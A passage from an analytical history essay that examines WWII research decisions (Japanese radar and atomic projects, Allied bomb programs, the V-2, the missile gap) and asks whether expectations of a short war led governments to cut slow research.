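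The army's first radar transmitted continuously rather than in short pulses, so its operators had no separate echoes to time. In March 1940 the army ordered a three-watt continuous set into production, and in 1941 it began operating 120 of them along the Sea of Japan to watch for Soviet bombers. The sets were inaccurate at long range, and the army stopped developing them.

Two events in early 1941 changed the navy's mind. A naval mission to Germany inspected radars there and brought back technical reports. Then, in March, British ships with radar surprised an Italian squadron at night off Cape Matapan and sank two heavy cruisers and two destroyers within five minutes. The Japanese did not know that British codebreakers had alerted their fleet to the Italians, so they credited the victory to radar alone. On 2 August 1941 the navy ministry ordered a crash program of radar development.

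That was about four months before Pearl Harbor, while the leadership was debating whether to go to war. Göring had responded to the war in Europe by ordering slow research to stop, whereas the Japanese navy was speeding up work on a technology it had neglected. This is strong evidence against premise 2. Japan neglected radar most in the 1930s, when there was no war with America for its leaders to be optimistic about.

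A preference for attack might still connect Japan's bet on a short war to its neglect of radar, because the army and navy both thought of radar as defensive. Commanders counting on rapid conquest have less use for a device that warns of enemy bombers. But the naval historians Evans and Peattie consider this explanation possible but not demonstrable, and the navy changed its mind about radar once it saw that the technology could help it attack.

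### Too late at Midway, and too divided afterwards

The crash program delivered its first production sets in late November 1941. They were land-based, had a range of 35 miles and often broke down in the tropics. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of its warships could use radar to find other ships or aim guns, and none of its aircraft carried radar. In June 1942 two Japanese battleships had experimental sets, but the navy sent both ships with the force attacking the Aleutian Islands. No Japanese ship at Midway had radar, and American dive bombers were almost directly overhead before the carriers' lookouts saw them.

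Radar might not have saved those carriers. Parshall and Tully, in their detailed history of the battle, point out that a fleet also needs a place to combine radar reports and a way to pass orders to its pilots. Japanese fighters had poor radios, and every aircraft used the same frequency.

After another costly surprise off Guadalcanal in October 1942, the naval staff demanded faster development but set specifications that were impossible to meet in the time available. In spring 1943 the navy decided to fit radar to every type of warship when it could. The sets sometimes worked well. On the night of 5 July 1943, a Japanese destroyer group in the Kula Gulf detected a larger American force first and sank one of its destroyers with torpedoes. The American commander thought a submarine had sunk it.

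Even so, Japanese radar in 1945 was only about as good as British radar in 1940 or American radar in 1942. After the war, American investigators mainly blamed the high command for failing to see radar's importance early. The Office of the Secretary of Defense repeats this, but also calls rivalry between the army and navy the most significant obstacle. The two explanations are easier to reconcile because indifference accounts for most of the delay before August 1941, while rivalry did more damage later, when everyone wanted radar.

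The rivalry between the army and navy was very wasteful. Manufacturers kept separate development and production sections for each service, and needed permission to tell one about the other's radar sets. The two services built independent warning networks and developed different equipment, on different frequencies, for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. When they tried to standardise this equipment, they lost the ability to make that distinction. The army did not set up a central radar institute until June 1943, and the navy consolidated its electronics research only in early 1945. Civilian scientists could not go aboard warships to see how their equipment performed.

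Limited capacity explains some of the shortfall. By one estimate, Japan had only 5 to 10% of the research staff that the Americans thought a full radar program required, and its electronics industry struggled to make good vacuum tubes. By the end of 1944, American bombing had destroyed or displaced about 80% of Japan's capacity to make microwave equipment. Germany offered little help because it considered Japan a weak ally and feared that the Allies would capture anything it shared.

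Japan could not have matched the Allies in radar whatever its leaders decided. But its navy could detect ships with a 10-centimetre set in 1939, and it could probably have had simple shipborne radar before 1942 if it had assigned more engineers and shared its work with the army. That part of the failure was due to neglect, though for reasons unrelated to how long leaders expected the war to last.

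### Two atomic projects

The Japanese army began studying the atomic bomb in April 1940, when Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda, who ran an army aviation research institute, ordered a preliminary study. It reported in October that a bomb might be possible and that Japan might have enough uranium ore. Yasuda then wanted a fuller feasibility study, which went to Yoshio Nishina, Japan's leading nuclear physicist. Nishina had worked with Bohr in Copenhagen and ran a laboratory of more than 110 scientists at Riken, the national research institute in Tokyo. He was unenthusiastic because he wanted to finish a new cyclotron.

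The Nuclear Museum, an American history site, dates the official start of the atomic research project, known as Ni-Go, to April 1941. The project grew in August 1942, when the army gave Nishina a year for basic research and another for a feasibility study, and let him keep ten young scientists out of the draft. Its research group did not meet formally until January 1943. Two scientists did most of the work until March 1944, when ten recent graduates joined them.

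In March 1943, Nishina chose thermal diffusion to enrich uranium. He ruled out other methods for lack of time, money and technology. The researchers put a uranium gas in a tube with one hot wall and one cold wall, where the lighter molecules should gather slightly more on the hot side. Harteck and Groth had given up on the same principle in Germany in 1941. Nishina's team began running the separator in July 1944. In February 1945, the team tested the product with a cyclotron and found that the device had separated no uranium-235. Bombs destroyed the building in April.

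In late November 1941, less than two weeks before Pearl Harbor, the navy decided to begin its own fission research. Nishina proposed merging the projects under the army, but the navy would not give up its own. From May 1943 it backed a group of seven senior scientists and a few assistants at Kyoto Imperial University. FAS's *Nuclear Weapons Program* calls this the F-Go project, under Bunsaku Arakatsu. The group tried to design a centrifuge, but Japan could not build one that spun even half as fast as they needed. On 21 July 1945, five days after the American test, the group agreed that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready for the war.

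### The navy committee's forecast

Before it backed the Kyoto group, the navy asked a committee of physicists whether a bomb was feasible. Captain Yoji Ito, who had gone to Germany to study radar, proposed the committee, and *Comparative History of Early Nuclear Projects in Japan, Germany, and Russia* confirms that Nishina chaired it. The committee met from July 1942 to March 1943, and its main worries were the supply of uranium and the fact that nobody in Japan had ever separated uranium-235.

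According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee's members thought the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither it nor Germany could finish one during the war. They estimated Japan would need ten years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense gives a milder version, in which the committee thought even the Americans would find it very difficult to develop a bomb in wartime. Either way, the committee's report was discouraging, and the navy concentrated on other work, including radar.

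The committee's forecast that nobody would finish a bomb "during the war" was wrong because the committee misjudged the speed of the work, not the length of the war. Its reasons for pessimism were technical, and an estimate of ten years for Japan would have ruled out a Japanese bomb in a war of almost any length. The Americans were 28 months from their first test when the committee broke up in March 1943. The committee underestimated what the United States could do by trying several methods at once and paying for factories before the research was complete. The German army also considered the bomb too slow to matter in the war, but it was judging mainly its own program, and it was right about that.

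Japan's leaders misjudged the enemy's timetable in conventional warfare as well. In March 1942 they concluded that the United States would not begin a full counter-offensive until mid-1943, but American marines landed on Guadalcanal in August 1942. Hata suggests the Japanese may have relied on an American newspaper, which had published the secret US mobilisation plan days before Pearl Harbor.

A correct forecast of the American bomb could have affected Japan's strategy of holding on until the United States tired of the war, though it would not have helped Japan build its own bomb. With atomic bombs by 1945, the United States could win before it tired. Knowing this would have given Japan's leaders a reason to seek peace earlier, but they might not have acted on it.

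### Whether more money would have produced a bomb

Tatsusaburo Suzuki, a physicist on the project, claimed long afterwards that his team of 50 could have built a bomb within a year with more money (Christian Science Monitor, *Japan Eyed Bomb, Favored Using It*). FAS also writes that the military did not back its commitment with adequate resources. If they are right, Japan underfunded a program that could have changed the war.

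The shortage of uranium makes Suzuki's claim very hard to believe. In spring 1943 Nishina had just over two pounds of uranium oxide for experiments. Searches in Korea found too little to extract efficiently, and Japan could not ship home the ore it found in Manchuria. Germany promised two tons but delivered none. One submarine sank on the way, and another surrendered to the Americans in May 1945. It was carrying 1,200 pounds of uranium oxide, according to Physics Today's *Atomic plans return to Japan*. That cargo contained little more than 3 kilograms of uranium-235. Even two tons of pure uranium would have contained only about 14 kilograms, far less than the Americans put into their first uranium bomb.

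Japan's limited industrial capacity was another obstacle. Japanese scientists calculated that a serious bomb project would take a tenth of the country's electricity and half its copper. The share of electricity was about three times that estimated for a German project. Japan was already short of ships and aircraft, and building a bomb would have meant giving up much of its other war production.

It is less clear how much a shortage of scientists limited the work. Grunden (2005), in *Secret weapons and World War II*, the main history behind the Office of the Secretary of Defense's account, puts the military projects' research staff at no more than 20 to 30 at any one time and concludes that Japan had too few scientists for a large effort. But Nishina's laboratory alone had several times that number, so staffing also depended on scientists' willingness to take part. The best-qualified physicists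 mostly avoided active involvement in the projects, and rivalry between universities made it hard for those who did take part to work together. Many thought no country could build a bomb during the war. They treated the work as pure scholarship, which brought in funds and kept young researchers out of the army.

A government more determined to have a bomb could have overcome some of that reluctance. It could also have merged the two projects, a step the army and navy began to discuss only in the summer of 1944 and were still negotiating almost a year later. But neither team had managed to separate uranium, so merging them would have saved effort without producing any uranium-235. A 23-page document based on an officer's interviews with Nishina includes diagrams of a weak bomb, but Japan had no fissile material for it. HistoryNet's *Japan's Secret War* reviews a book claiming that Japan test-fired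 a bomb in 1945, but the army's project had separated no uranium-235 by that February, and the navy's scientists still thought a wartime bomb unlikely in late July.

Premise 3 therefore fails much more clearly for the Japanese bomb than for Japanese radar. Given what the committee knew about uranium and enrichment, the navy was right to put radar first in 1943, even though the committee was wrong about the Americans. Japan could improve radar within months with the engineers and vacuum tubes it had, but no amount of money would have given Nishina enough uranium for a bomb by 1945.

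## The Allies also cut slow research: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union

Four months after Göring's stop order, General Henry Arnold, the head of the American army's air arm, issued a similar one. On 6 June 1940 he gave first priority to building types of aircraft that were already in production, according to "The Quest for Better Weapons", a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Eight days later he assured the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that he was making every effort to defer research and development. He told his own staff that the army wanted planes it could have within six months or a year, "certainly not more than two years hence". If such cut-off rules lose wars, Arnold's order should have done the American war effort some harm.

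### Arnold's deferral of June 1940

Nothing suggests that Arnold expected a short war. The United States was not yet fighting, Germany was overrunning France, and Roosevelt had just called for 50,000 aircraft for an air corps that was still tiny. Arnold needed ordinary planes soon, and engineers designing planes for 1943 could not help build planes for 1941. Fear of losing soon can therefore lead to cuts in slow research, just as the expectation of a quick victory can.

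The order delayed at least three experimental fighters (the Curtiss XP-46, the Republic XP-47 and the Lockheed XP-49) and one bomber (the North American XB-28). Some experimental work continued, and when deliveries fell behind schedule that summer, manufacturers complained that development was taking up engineers they needed for production. In September Arnold told the Materiel Division, which managed aircraft development, to defer all such projects and release the engineers until deliveries caught up. The division answered in October that production already came first and that further deferrals would not speed it up. Arnold apparently accepted this.

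The policy began to ease at the end of the year. On 30 December Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, called for "all possible speed" on advanced research. Arnold visited Britain in April 1941 and was greatly impressed by its research. In May the Materiel Division urged manufacturers to make full use of their experimental resources. By then Britain was in less danger and American factories were making progress, so the original reason for the order had weakened. From Pearl Harbor until production peaked in 1943, the air force again often chose quantity over quality, but it never repeated the cuts of 1940.

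*The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls these decisions sound. It concedes that the United States lagged in jet propulsion, which caused "moments of the gravest apprehension", but concludes that the air force had enough planes and they were good enough. Here the service is judging itself, and judging by the outcome. That is weak evidence, because the United States had such an industrial advantage that it could probably have won the air war even after several worse decisions.

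Arnold's policy is better justified by what he knew in 1940 than by the victory. The air corps was desperately short of planes, and he could undo a deferral by giving the engineers back, as he did after eleven months. The case that the order caused the lag in jets is also weak, since all four of the delayed aircraft had propellers.

### Research for this war

Roosevelt approved a civilian committee to develop new weapons in the same month as Arnold's order. A year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's senior colleagues, thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

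This cut-off rule has no fixed date. A project that needs three years passes if officials expect four more years of war and fails if they expect two. Göring's deadline of 1940 or shortly afterwards would have stayed the same however the war went. Officials can move a cut-off tied to the end of the war as their forecast changes, but if the forecast is wrong, the cut-off will be too.

Bush used the rule to choose between two of the most ambitious weapons of the period, preferring the atomic bomb to advanced rockets because the bomb had "a better chance of being developed during this war". One of OSRD's two largest divisions worked on simpler rockets, but Bush considered the advanced kind a weapon for future wars. He was right about the bomb, but only narrowly, since the first test came a month before Japan announced its surrender.

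OSRD's spending grew from $6.2 million in the year to mid-1941 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after. In total it spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. By spring 1943, when it handed the atomic work to the army, it had committed $19 million to atomic work and $28 million to radar. Money was hardly a constraint, and OSRD had more trouble finding enough scientists. It typically wrote contracts for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that it would renew them if the work went well. This resembles the staged payments in the worked example, except that OSRD ran hundreds of such projects at once.

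Some of OSRD's work still finished too late for the war. After Japan seized Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all its supply of quinine, the standard malaria drug. OSRD's medical branch supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. One of the results was chloroquine, which transformed malaria treatment after the war. During the war, troops took atabrine, an older drug that had unpleasant side effects but that researchers had shown by 1943 to be safe enough. A strict cut-off rule might have ended the search at that point and delayed chloroquine.

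OSRD supported a program to make penicillin artificially, and scientists promised results within months. They failed, while companies growing the natural mould raised monthly output from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. The program may have slowed those companies, because they had reason to hesitate before building large plants that an artificial process could soon make worthless. The chemists' findings did help others develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

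Gross and Sampat (2021) argue in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that a government in an extreme crisis can reasonably sacrifice long-term efficiency for quick results, because "without short-run impact there may not be a long run". They also argue that spending too little on research in a crisis usually does more harm than spending too much, which is a reason to fund several competing approaches. The first argument supports a cut-off rule while the second supports making exceptions to it, and only a government with plenty of scientists and factories can do much of both. Gross and Sampat also warn that much of OSRD's history comes from the people who ran it, who had their own ideas about how the country should remember it.

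As the war neared its end, the American air force gave research and development first priority. Production had caught up with demand, so engineers were easier to spare. In September 1944 the air force protested against plans to start winding down OSRD as soon as Germany was beaten, and late that year Arnold appointed a group of scientists to collect ideas for new weapons, including ones for use after the war. By then it was reasonable to expect the war to end fairly soon, and the air force responded by looking further ahead. This counts against premise 2, since an approaching victory frees people and leaves the post-war value of their research intact.

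### Britain's case for a bomb after the war

Britain had much less to spare. After Frisch and Peierls wrote their short study of a uranium bomb in early 1940, the government set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. In its final reports, which it approved on 15 July 1941, the committee wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief".

The MAUD Committee (1941) concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost around £5 million. The chemical company ICI thought a plant could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb by late 1943. The committee argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, unless every country disarmed completely, because no nation would want to be without such a decisive weapon.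 It did not predict how long the war would last.

This is the post-war value term in the earlier decision rule, and Göring's order gave it no weight. The committee also proposed spending in stages, since very large sums would not be needed until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the enrichment plant. But it warned that any considerable delay would delay the bomb by the same amount of time.

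The committee applied its own cut-off rule to nuclear reactors. Its second report called them very promising for the future but not worth considering during the war, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The main report likewise set heavy water aside as useful only for processes unlikely to have immediate war value. Putting off reactors was a mistake, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium from one. The mistake did little harm because the Americans were working on reactors anyway.

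The cost estimate was much further off. At the wartime exchange rate £5 million was about $20 million, and the Americans went on to spend more than $1 billion on enrichment. They were in a hurry and tried several methods at once, so a more patient program would have cost less, but Britain could not have afforded anything close to what they spent. On 30 July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, recommended moving the work to the United States while Britain still had something to contribute. The committee's argument about post-war value was good, but a more accurate cost estimate might have led the British government to reject a project that was worth doing, at least for its richer ally.

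### How the United States moved from a hedge to a crash program

Ord puts American spending on the bomb at $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a slightly higher total of $1.89 billion for 1942 to 1945. The Office of the Secretary of Defense records several of the steps in between, starting with grants for the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who had fled Italy and Germany. The list of contracts comes from *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942). The sums below overlap.

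| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1939 | First research grant from a navy laboratory | $1,500 |
| Late 1939 | Army money for Fermi and Szilard | $6,000 |
| December 1941 | Bush reorganises the work, the day before Pearl Harbor | over $1 million |
| March 1942 | 26 contracts that Bush lists for Roosevelt | about $2.6 million |
| December 1942 | Roosevelt approves uranium and plutonium plants | $400 million |
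| 1942–45 | Whole project | $1.89 billion |

In the spring of 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences considered whether uranium research deserved more money. Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that atomic bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. That was about four years away, close to the estimate that German physicists reportedly gave Speer in 1942. But the American committee was thinking of "a struggle which may continue for a decade or more", and a bomb that took four years to develop would be ready well before the end of a war that long.

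This is the best evidence in any of these cases that expected war length affected advice about a weapon. The evidence is limited because the committee was advising a country still at peace and did not ask for a bomb program. The committee recommended six months of intensified research and then a review, which might show that the physicists were more useful elsewhere. It also thought the work would take few people from other defence projects, because most of the physicists involved lacked the qualifications for important positions in them. Britain's hedge also took little away from other war work, because the authorities considered Frisch and Peierls a security risk and kept them out of radar research, which left them time to think about uranium.

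The MAUD findings then made a bomb look nearer and more certain. The American official in charge of uranium research, Lyman Briggs, had locked the British reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in the British program, discovered this on a visit in August 1941 and took the news to Bush and other leading scientists. On 9 October Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace that a bomb was possible before the war ended. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* notes that he did not wait for Compton's latest committee to finish checking the British conclusions.

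When Compton reported again on 6 November, he estimated that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. His cost estimate was too low by a factor of more than ten. Three months later the German army's experts estimated the amount needed at 10 to 100 kilograms. The two governments had almost the same rough figure for the most important quantity in the problem but made opposite decisions.

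Roosevelt did not reply until 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. By then the effort was already accelerating. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that on 18 December Conant told the scientists in charge that only the military value of bombs justified an all-out effort. In March Bush told Roosevelt that the bomb looked more powerful and easier to produce than before, but that the schedule was unchanged. In *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), Roosevelt answered that time was "very much of the essence". He treated a long lead time as a reason to hurry, whereas the German army, judging its own program at about the same time, treated it as a reason to drop the weapon. Fear of a German bomb contributed to Roosevelt's urgency, although Bush admitted in his March letter that he knew nothing about the state of the enemy's program.

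The project then became a crash program, a very large, fast commitment that accepts waste to save time. In May 1942 there were five possible ways to make bomb material, and nobody knew which would work at scale. The scientists leading the research proposed pilot plants for all five. The army took over construction while OSRD continued the research. The first reactor, which ran in December 1942, was so weak that it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. By 1943 the project had dropped two of the five methods, centrifuges and heavy-water reactors.

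Discussion of the bomb's post-war value resumed once success seemed likely. In *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked in December for at least $315 million and for instructions on the bomb's place in post-war international relations. That month the Americans began restricting what they told the British, partly because they wanted the advantage for themselves after the war. A year earlier, Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had hesitated over Roosevelt's offer of collaboration for much the same reason.

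Most of the money went on factories. On Brookings' figures, research and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, together took less than 8%. A hedge made sense because research could settle many of the doubts before anyone had to pay for the factories. But Ord describes a poorly run committee with few resources that held the American program back for half the war. The worked example showed how quickly delay reduces the value of a hedge. The bomb was ready only weeks before the war ended, so a further delay of a few months would have made it useless for that war.

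### The Soviet Union stops and starts again

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear program from 1939. When Germany invaded in 1941, the government made it a much lower priority. According to Ord, the program did not regain a moderate level of support until 1943, when it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

Ord does not give the government's reasons, so it is unclear how long Soviet leaders expected the war to last. Optimism is a very unlikely explanation, since the German army was advancing towards Moscow. A weapon that might arrive in 1945 was of little use to a state in that position. The Soviet situation fits Gross and Sampat's idea of an extreme crisis better than anything the Americans faced.

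The restart is harder to explain as a contribution to the war. Fifty people could not have built a bomb in time, even with enough uranium, which the Soviet Union did not have. Judging by the size of the team, it makes more sense as a hedge for the post-war period. The Soviet Union later made up some of the lost time by spying very successfully on the American and British programs and by taking uranium from Germany, which brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. It tested its first bomb in August 1949. Nobody in Moscow could have counted on the spying or the German uranium in 1941, so the cut was a good decision mainly because of the invasion, and it did little long-term harm partly through luck.

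### What the Allies did differently

In 2015 the Office of the Secretary of Defense studied the radar and atomic programs to draw general conclusions. The study, prompted by a worry about short wars, warns that planners had become used to wars in which weapons do not have time to change. The ground campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, for example, lasted 100 hours. The study recommends central direction, support from senior leaders, applied research, cooperation with allies, and close work between the armed forces, universities and industry. It also warns against rivalry between services, excessive secrecy and complacency.

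This is sensible advice, but the study covers only two technologies and four countries. With so few cases, almost anything the winners did can look like a cause of their success. The study also leaves out the Soviet Union, which was on the winning side and shelved its bomb project. Several of the conclusions look weaker when checked against the details.

Central direction could make mistakes worse. Germany's most damaging decision about radar, made centrally in January 1939, concentrated all work on longer waves. In America, the failure of Briggs's committee to circulate the MAUD reports mattered so much because it was the central body for uranium research. OSRD worked better partly because Bush was a better judge of research, and partly because it had the resources to back several approaches at once.

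Rivalry between services was also common in the United States. The army's air force refused Navy proposals for a joint research committee in 1940 and again in 1944. The Navy sent liaison officers to every air force project it could while limiting access to its own. The air force also wanted control of its own radar development, which another branch of the army held until October 1944. Its leaders defended duplicated work as healthy competition. Japan's army and navy behaved in much the same way, but the results were far worse because duplication left both short of researchers, whereas it only cost the Americans money.

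Support from senior leaders may help explain why the United States built the bomb and Germany did not, but that support was partly a result of the technical case, because leaders tend to support what their advisers say will work. Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, but it received very little for two years. He committed serious money after his scientists told him that a bomb was feasible in time. Hitler refused to give the German project more help, and German physicists gave his government no such assurance.

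The study's finding on complacency comes closest to the argument about short wars. German radar detected a British bomber raid on the second day of the war. According to the study, this convinced military leaders that they did not need dramatic improvements and could move research effort to more pressing work. The British assumed that German scientists were very capable and kept planning for the next development. But this complacency was about the enemy's technology, and German leaders could have felt it even if they had expected a long war.

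The study's account of how close the race was is also doubtful. It describes the American and German bomb projects as nearly equal in spending and similar in scientific results in the winter of 1941–42. By 9 March 1942, however, Bush's list of contracts came to about $2.6 million, which at the official exchange rate was more than half of what the German project cost in the entire war. The Americans were also well ahead on plutonium and cyclotrons, so they were already better placed to expand.

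The evidence is strongest for the value of allies. Britain gave the United States the cavity magnetron in 1940 and the MAUD findings in 1941, and both changed what the Americans did. Germany and Japan gave each other almost nothing useful.

Hedging doesn't distinguish the two sides very well, because Germany and Japan also kept small atomic projects going. Both sides also reviewed their decisions as the war changed. Arnold reversed his policy in May 1941, when aircraft production was improving, and the German army reviewed its uranium project that December, when its campaign had stalled. The Americans could expand research because they had more and more to spend, whereas the German army was looking for things to cut.

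Spare resources therefore explain more of the difference than any rule about research. The American government could order 50,000 aircraft, fund hundreds of research contracts and still pay for the bomb. It could also recover from mistakes, including nearly two years of drift on uranium. Britain and the Soviet Union lacked the resources to do all this. Britain handed most of its bomb work to the United States, the Soviet Union set aside its own, and both won the war without a bomb of their own.

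## Spending too much: the V-2 rocket and races against absent rivals

Germany spent about two billion marks on the V-2, the world's first ballistic missile, or roughly 200 times what it spent on its uranium project. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, Neufeld checked the popular account of the program against wartime documents and found that disputes over priority delayed the missile by a few months at most. The popular account, which comes largely from the memoirs of Walter Dornberger, the army officer who ran the program, describes the V-2 as another neglected project that arrived too late to matter because Hitler's doubts kept it from top priority for years.

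### How the V-2's priority rose and fell

In 1936 the German army settled on a missile that would carry a one-tonne warhead 270 kilometres. That was twice the range and a hundred times the payload of the gun that had shelled Paris in 1918. The missile had never flown when war broke out, but the army already had a large research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast and was starting to build a factory for the missile next door.

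| Date | Change for the V-2 | The war at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | The army's commander wants it ready by September 1941 instead of 1943 | Germany invades Poland |
| November 1939 | Hitler cuts its steel from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month | Poland is beaten, but ammunition is short |
| July 1940 | A new priority list omits it for two weeks | France is beaten |
| September 1940 | It drops to the third priority level, then rises to the second in October | The air battle over Britain |
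| March 1941 | Development reaches the top level | Germany prepares to attack the Soviet Union |
| August 1941 | Hitler calls it revolutionary, and the factory soon reaches the top level too | Germany advances in the Soviet Union |
| December 1942 | Hitler approves mass production | A German army is trapped at Stalingrad |
| June 1943 | It outranks all other arms production | Germany has lost that army |

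The cut in steel in November 1939 reduced the planned factory from three assembly halls to one, but the army's commander ordered development to continue unchanged. In 1940 the disputes interfered with contracts for crucial parts three times, mostly affecting the guidance system. Even so, the head of guidance reported that his group had met almost all its goals for the year.

The engineering took much longer. The first flight missile blew up in a ground test in March 1942, and two launches then failed before a missile flew 190 kilometres that October. In the winter of 1943–44 missiles were still breaking up as they fell back through the atmosphere. The army first fired them at London and Paris in September 1944. If the factory had been ready sooner, it would have produced missiles that did not work.

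These decisions don't fit premise 2 well. Hitler cut the steel because the army was short of shells, which Neufeld considers a perfectly valid reason. He gave the program his strongest early support in August 1941, when he was confident of beating the Soviet Union. The loss of priority in the summer of 1940 fits better, because the victory over France persuaded Hitler to shift arms production from the army to the navy and air force. But he was shifting resources between services to fight Britain, rather than shifting them away from research with a long lead time.

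The program also survived a drive against unnecessary construction in January and February 1940, around the time of Göring's stop order, partly because Speer, then Hitler's architect, helped defend it. Dornberger also protected it by promising early results. A cut-off rule encourages such promises, and here they did some damage. For lack of time, the engineers kept a makeshift engine with eighteen small fuel injectors instead of designing a single large injector, and then struggled to put the engine into production.

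### What two billion marks bought

Germany launched about 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp, with little effect on the war. Together they carried at most 3,000 tonnes of explosive, less than the explosive power that Britain's MAUD Committee had predicted in 1941 for two atomic bombs. Germany spent an average of nearly 700,000 marks per missile launched. Thousands of prisoners died making the missiles underground.

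PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* says the rocket program was comparable in scale to the Manhattan Project. At the official exchange rate of about 2.5 marks to the dollar, the program's cost of two billion marks was $800 million, a little over 40% of the $1.89 billion the Americans spent on the bomb. But the German economy was much smaller. If it was about a third the size of the American one, as the two countries' electricity output suggests, the V-2 took a slightly larger share of the national economy than the bomb did. The comparison is rough because official exchange rates are a poor guide to wartime costs.

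The money Germany spent on the V-2 could have paid for a great deal of other research. The air ministry's planned budget for jet and rocket engines in 1940 and 1941 was about an eightieth of that sum, and even the American plutonium route cost less than a billion marks. That doesn't mean Germany could have built a bomb instead, because rocket engineers could not have supplied the missing heavy water, and some of the money paid for missiles built in 1944, when it was far too late to start on a bomb.

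Radar is a more realistic alternative because it needed the same electronics factories as the V-2. Early in 1943, at about the time of the Rotterdam crash, Dornberger wanted more of their capacity for the missile and said openly that radar would suffer.

Germany was willing to pay for advanced research, but it put far too much of the money into one poor choice, and it could have known this at the time. The factory as planned in late 1939 would have made 500 missiles a year, enough to deliver 500 tonnes of explosive. Hitler saw the problem in August 1941, when he said a few thousand a year would be unwise and asked for hundreds of thousands. Planners worked out that this would take up all of the country's aircraft production capacity. They eventually settled on 5,000 a year without telling him.

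The best argument for building the V-2 is that its designers expected it to land within a kilometre of its target, so a fairly small number could damage airports or railway yards. That estimate was based on theory and was far too optimistic. The technology also had enormous post-war value, but because Germany lost, the American, Soviet and French missile programs got the benefit.

Neufeld attributes the program's survival to salesmanship, to artillery officers who saw the missile as a bigger gun, and to a divided government that found it hard to stop a project with a powerful patron. Fear of foreign rivals also helped. In December 1939 Dornberger told his superiors that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all working intensively on long-range rockets, though he had no good intelligence for this. In January 1943 Hitler wanted urgent experiments on jamming American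 missiles, although Vannevar Bush had set such rockets aside.

### Fear of a German bomb

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the United States twice made the mistake of sprinting against a rival that was not sprinting. A sprint here is a crash program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. In Belfield's account, the United States sprinted for the atomic bomb out of fear of Germany, which decided in 1942 against a sprint of its own, and later for long-range missiles out of fear of a Soviet fleet that did not exist. Belfield wrote the essay to warn AI researchers who might one day urge a crash program out of fear of China.

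Belfield's complaint about the American weapons differs from the one about the V-2. The American weapons worked and were useful to the state that built them, but they made the world more dangerous sooner. The decision rule used so far counts only a weapon's value and cost to one government, so it would also need to count against a weapon the danger it creates and the rivals it provokes or helps.

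The fear of Germany was reasonable at first. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, reports that in 1942 American scientists thought Germany was between six months and two years ahead. German physicists had made many of the key discoveries, and the Americans considered them at least their equals. Germany also had the industry for a large program, and nobody doubted that Hitler would support one. But the Americans had almost no information about what the Germans were doing.

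Scientists tried to gather intelligence themselves but failed. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took over the task and sent a mission code-named Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe. The mission reached Italy that December and found little, but a year later in Strasbourg it captured papers that showed how far behind the Germans were. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* dates that discovery to November 1944.

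The Allies may have had a chance to find out earlier. According to a 1986 book by Arnold Kramish, a spy named Paul Rosbaud told British intelligence during the war that Germany had given up on a bomb. But the abstract of a conference talk, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, describes Kramish's account as thinly documented.

The discovery in Strasbourg did not stop the American project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign after learning that there was no German program to deter. By then the project's workforce had been shrinking for months because most of its plants were built, so cancelling it would have saved much less than in 1942. Japan was also still fighting. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, argues that the project's goal gradually changed from deterring Germany to building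 a weapon for the United States to use first.

Good intelligence about the German program would therefore have been very valuable in 1942, but it might not have changed the decision to build the bomb. The MAUD Committee's argument that the bomb would be useful after the war did not depend on a German program. Roosevelt could have accepted that argument and still built the bomb, but more slowly and cheaply.

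### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American defence experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and feared that it could use this lead to blackmail the West or launch a successful surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later wrote that a 1961 intelligence estimate found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats this figure.

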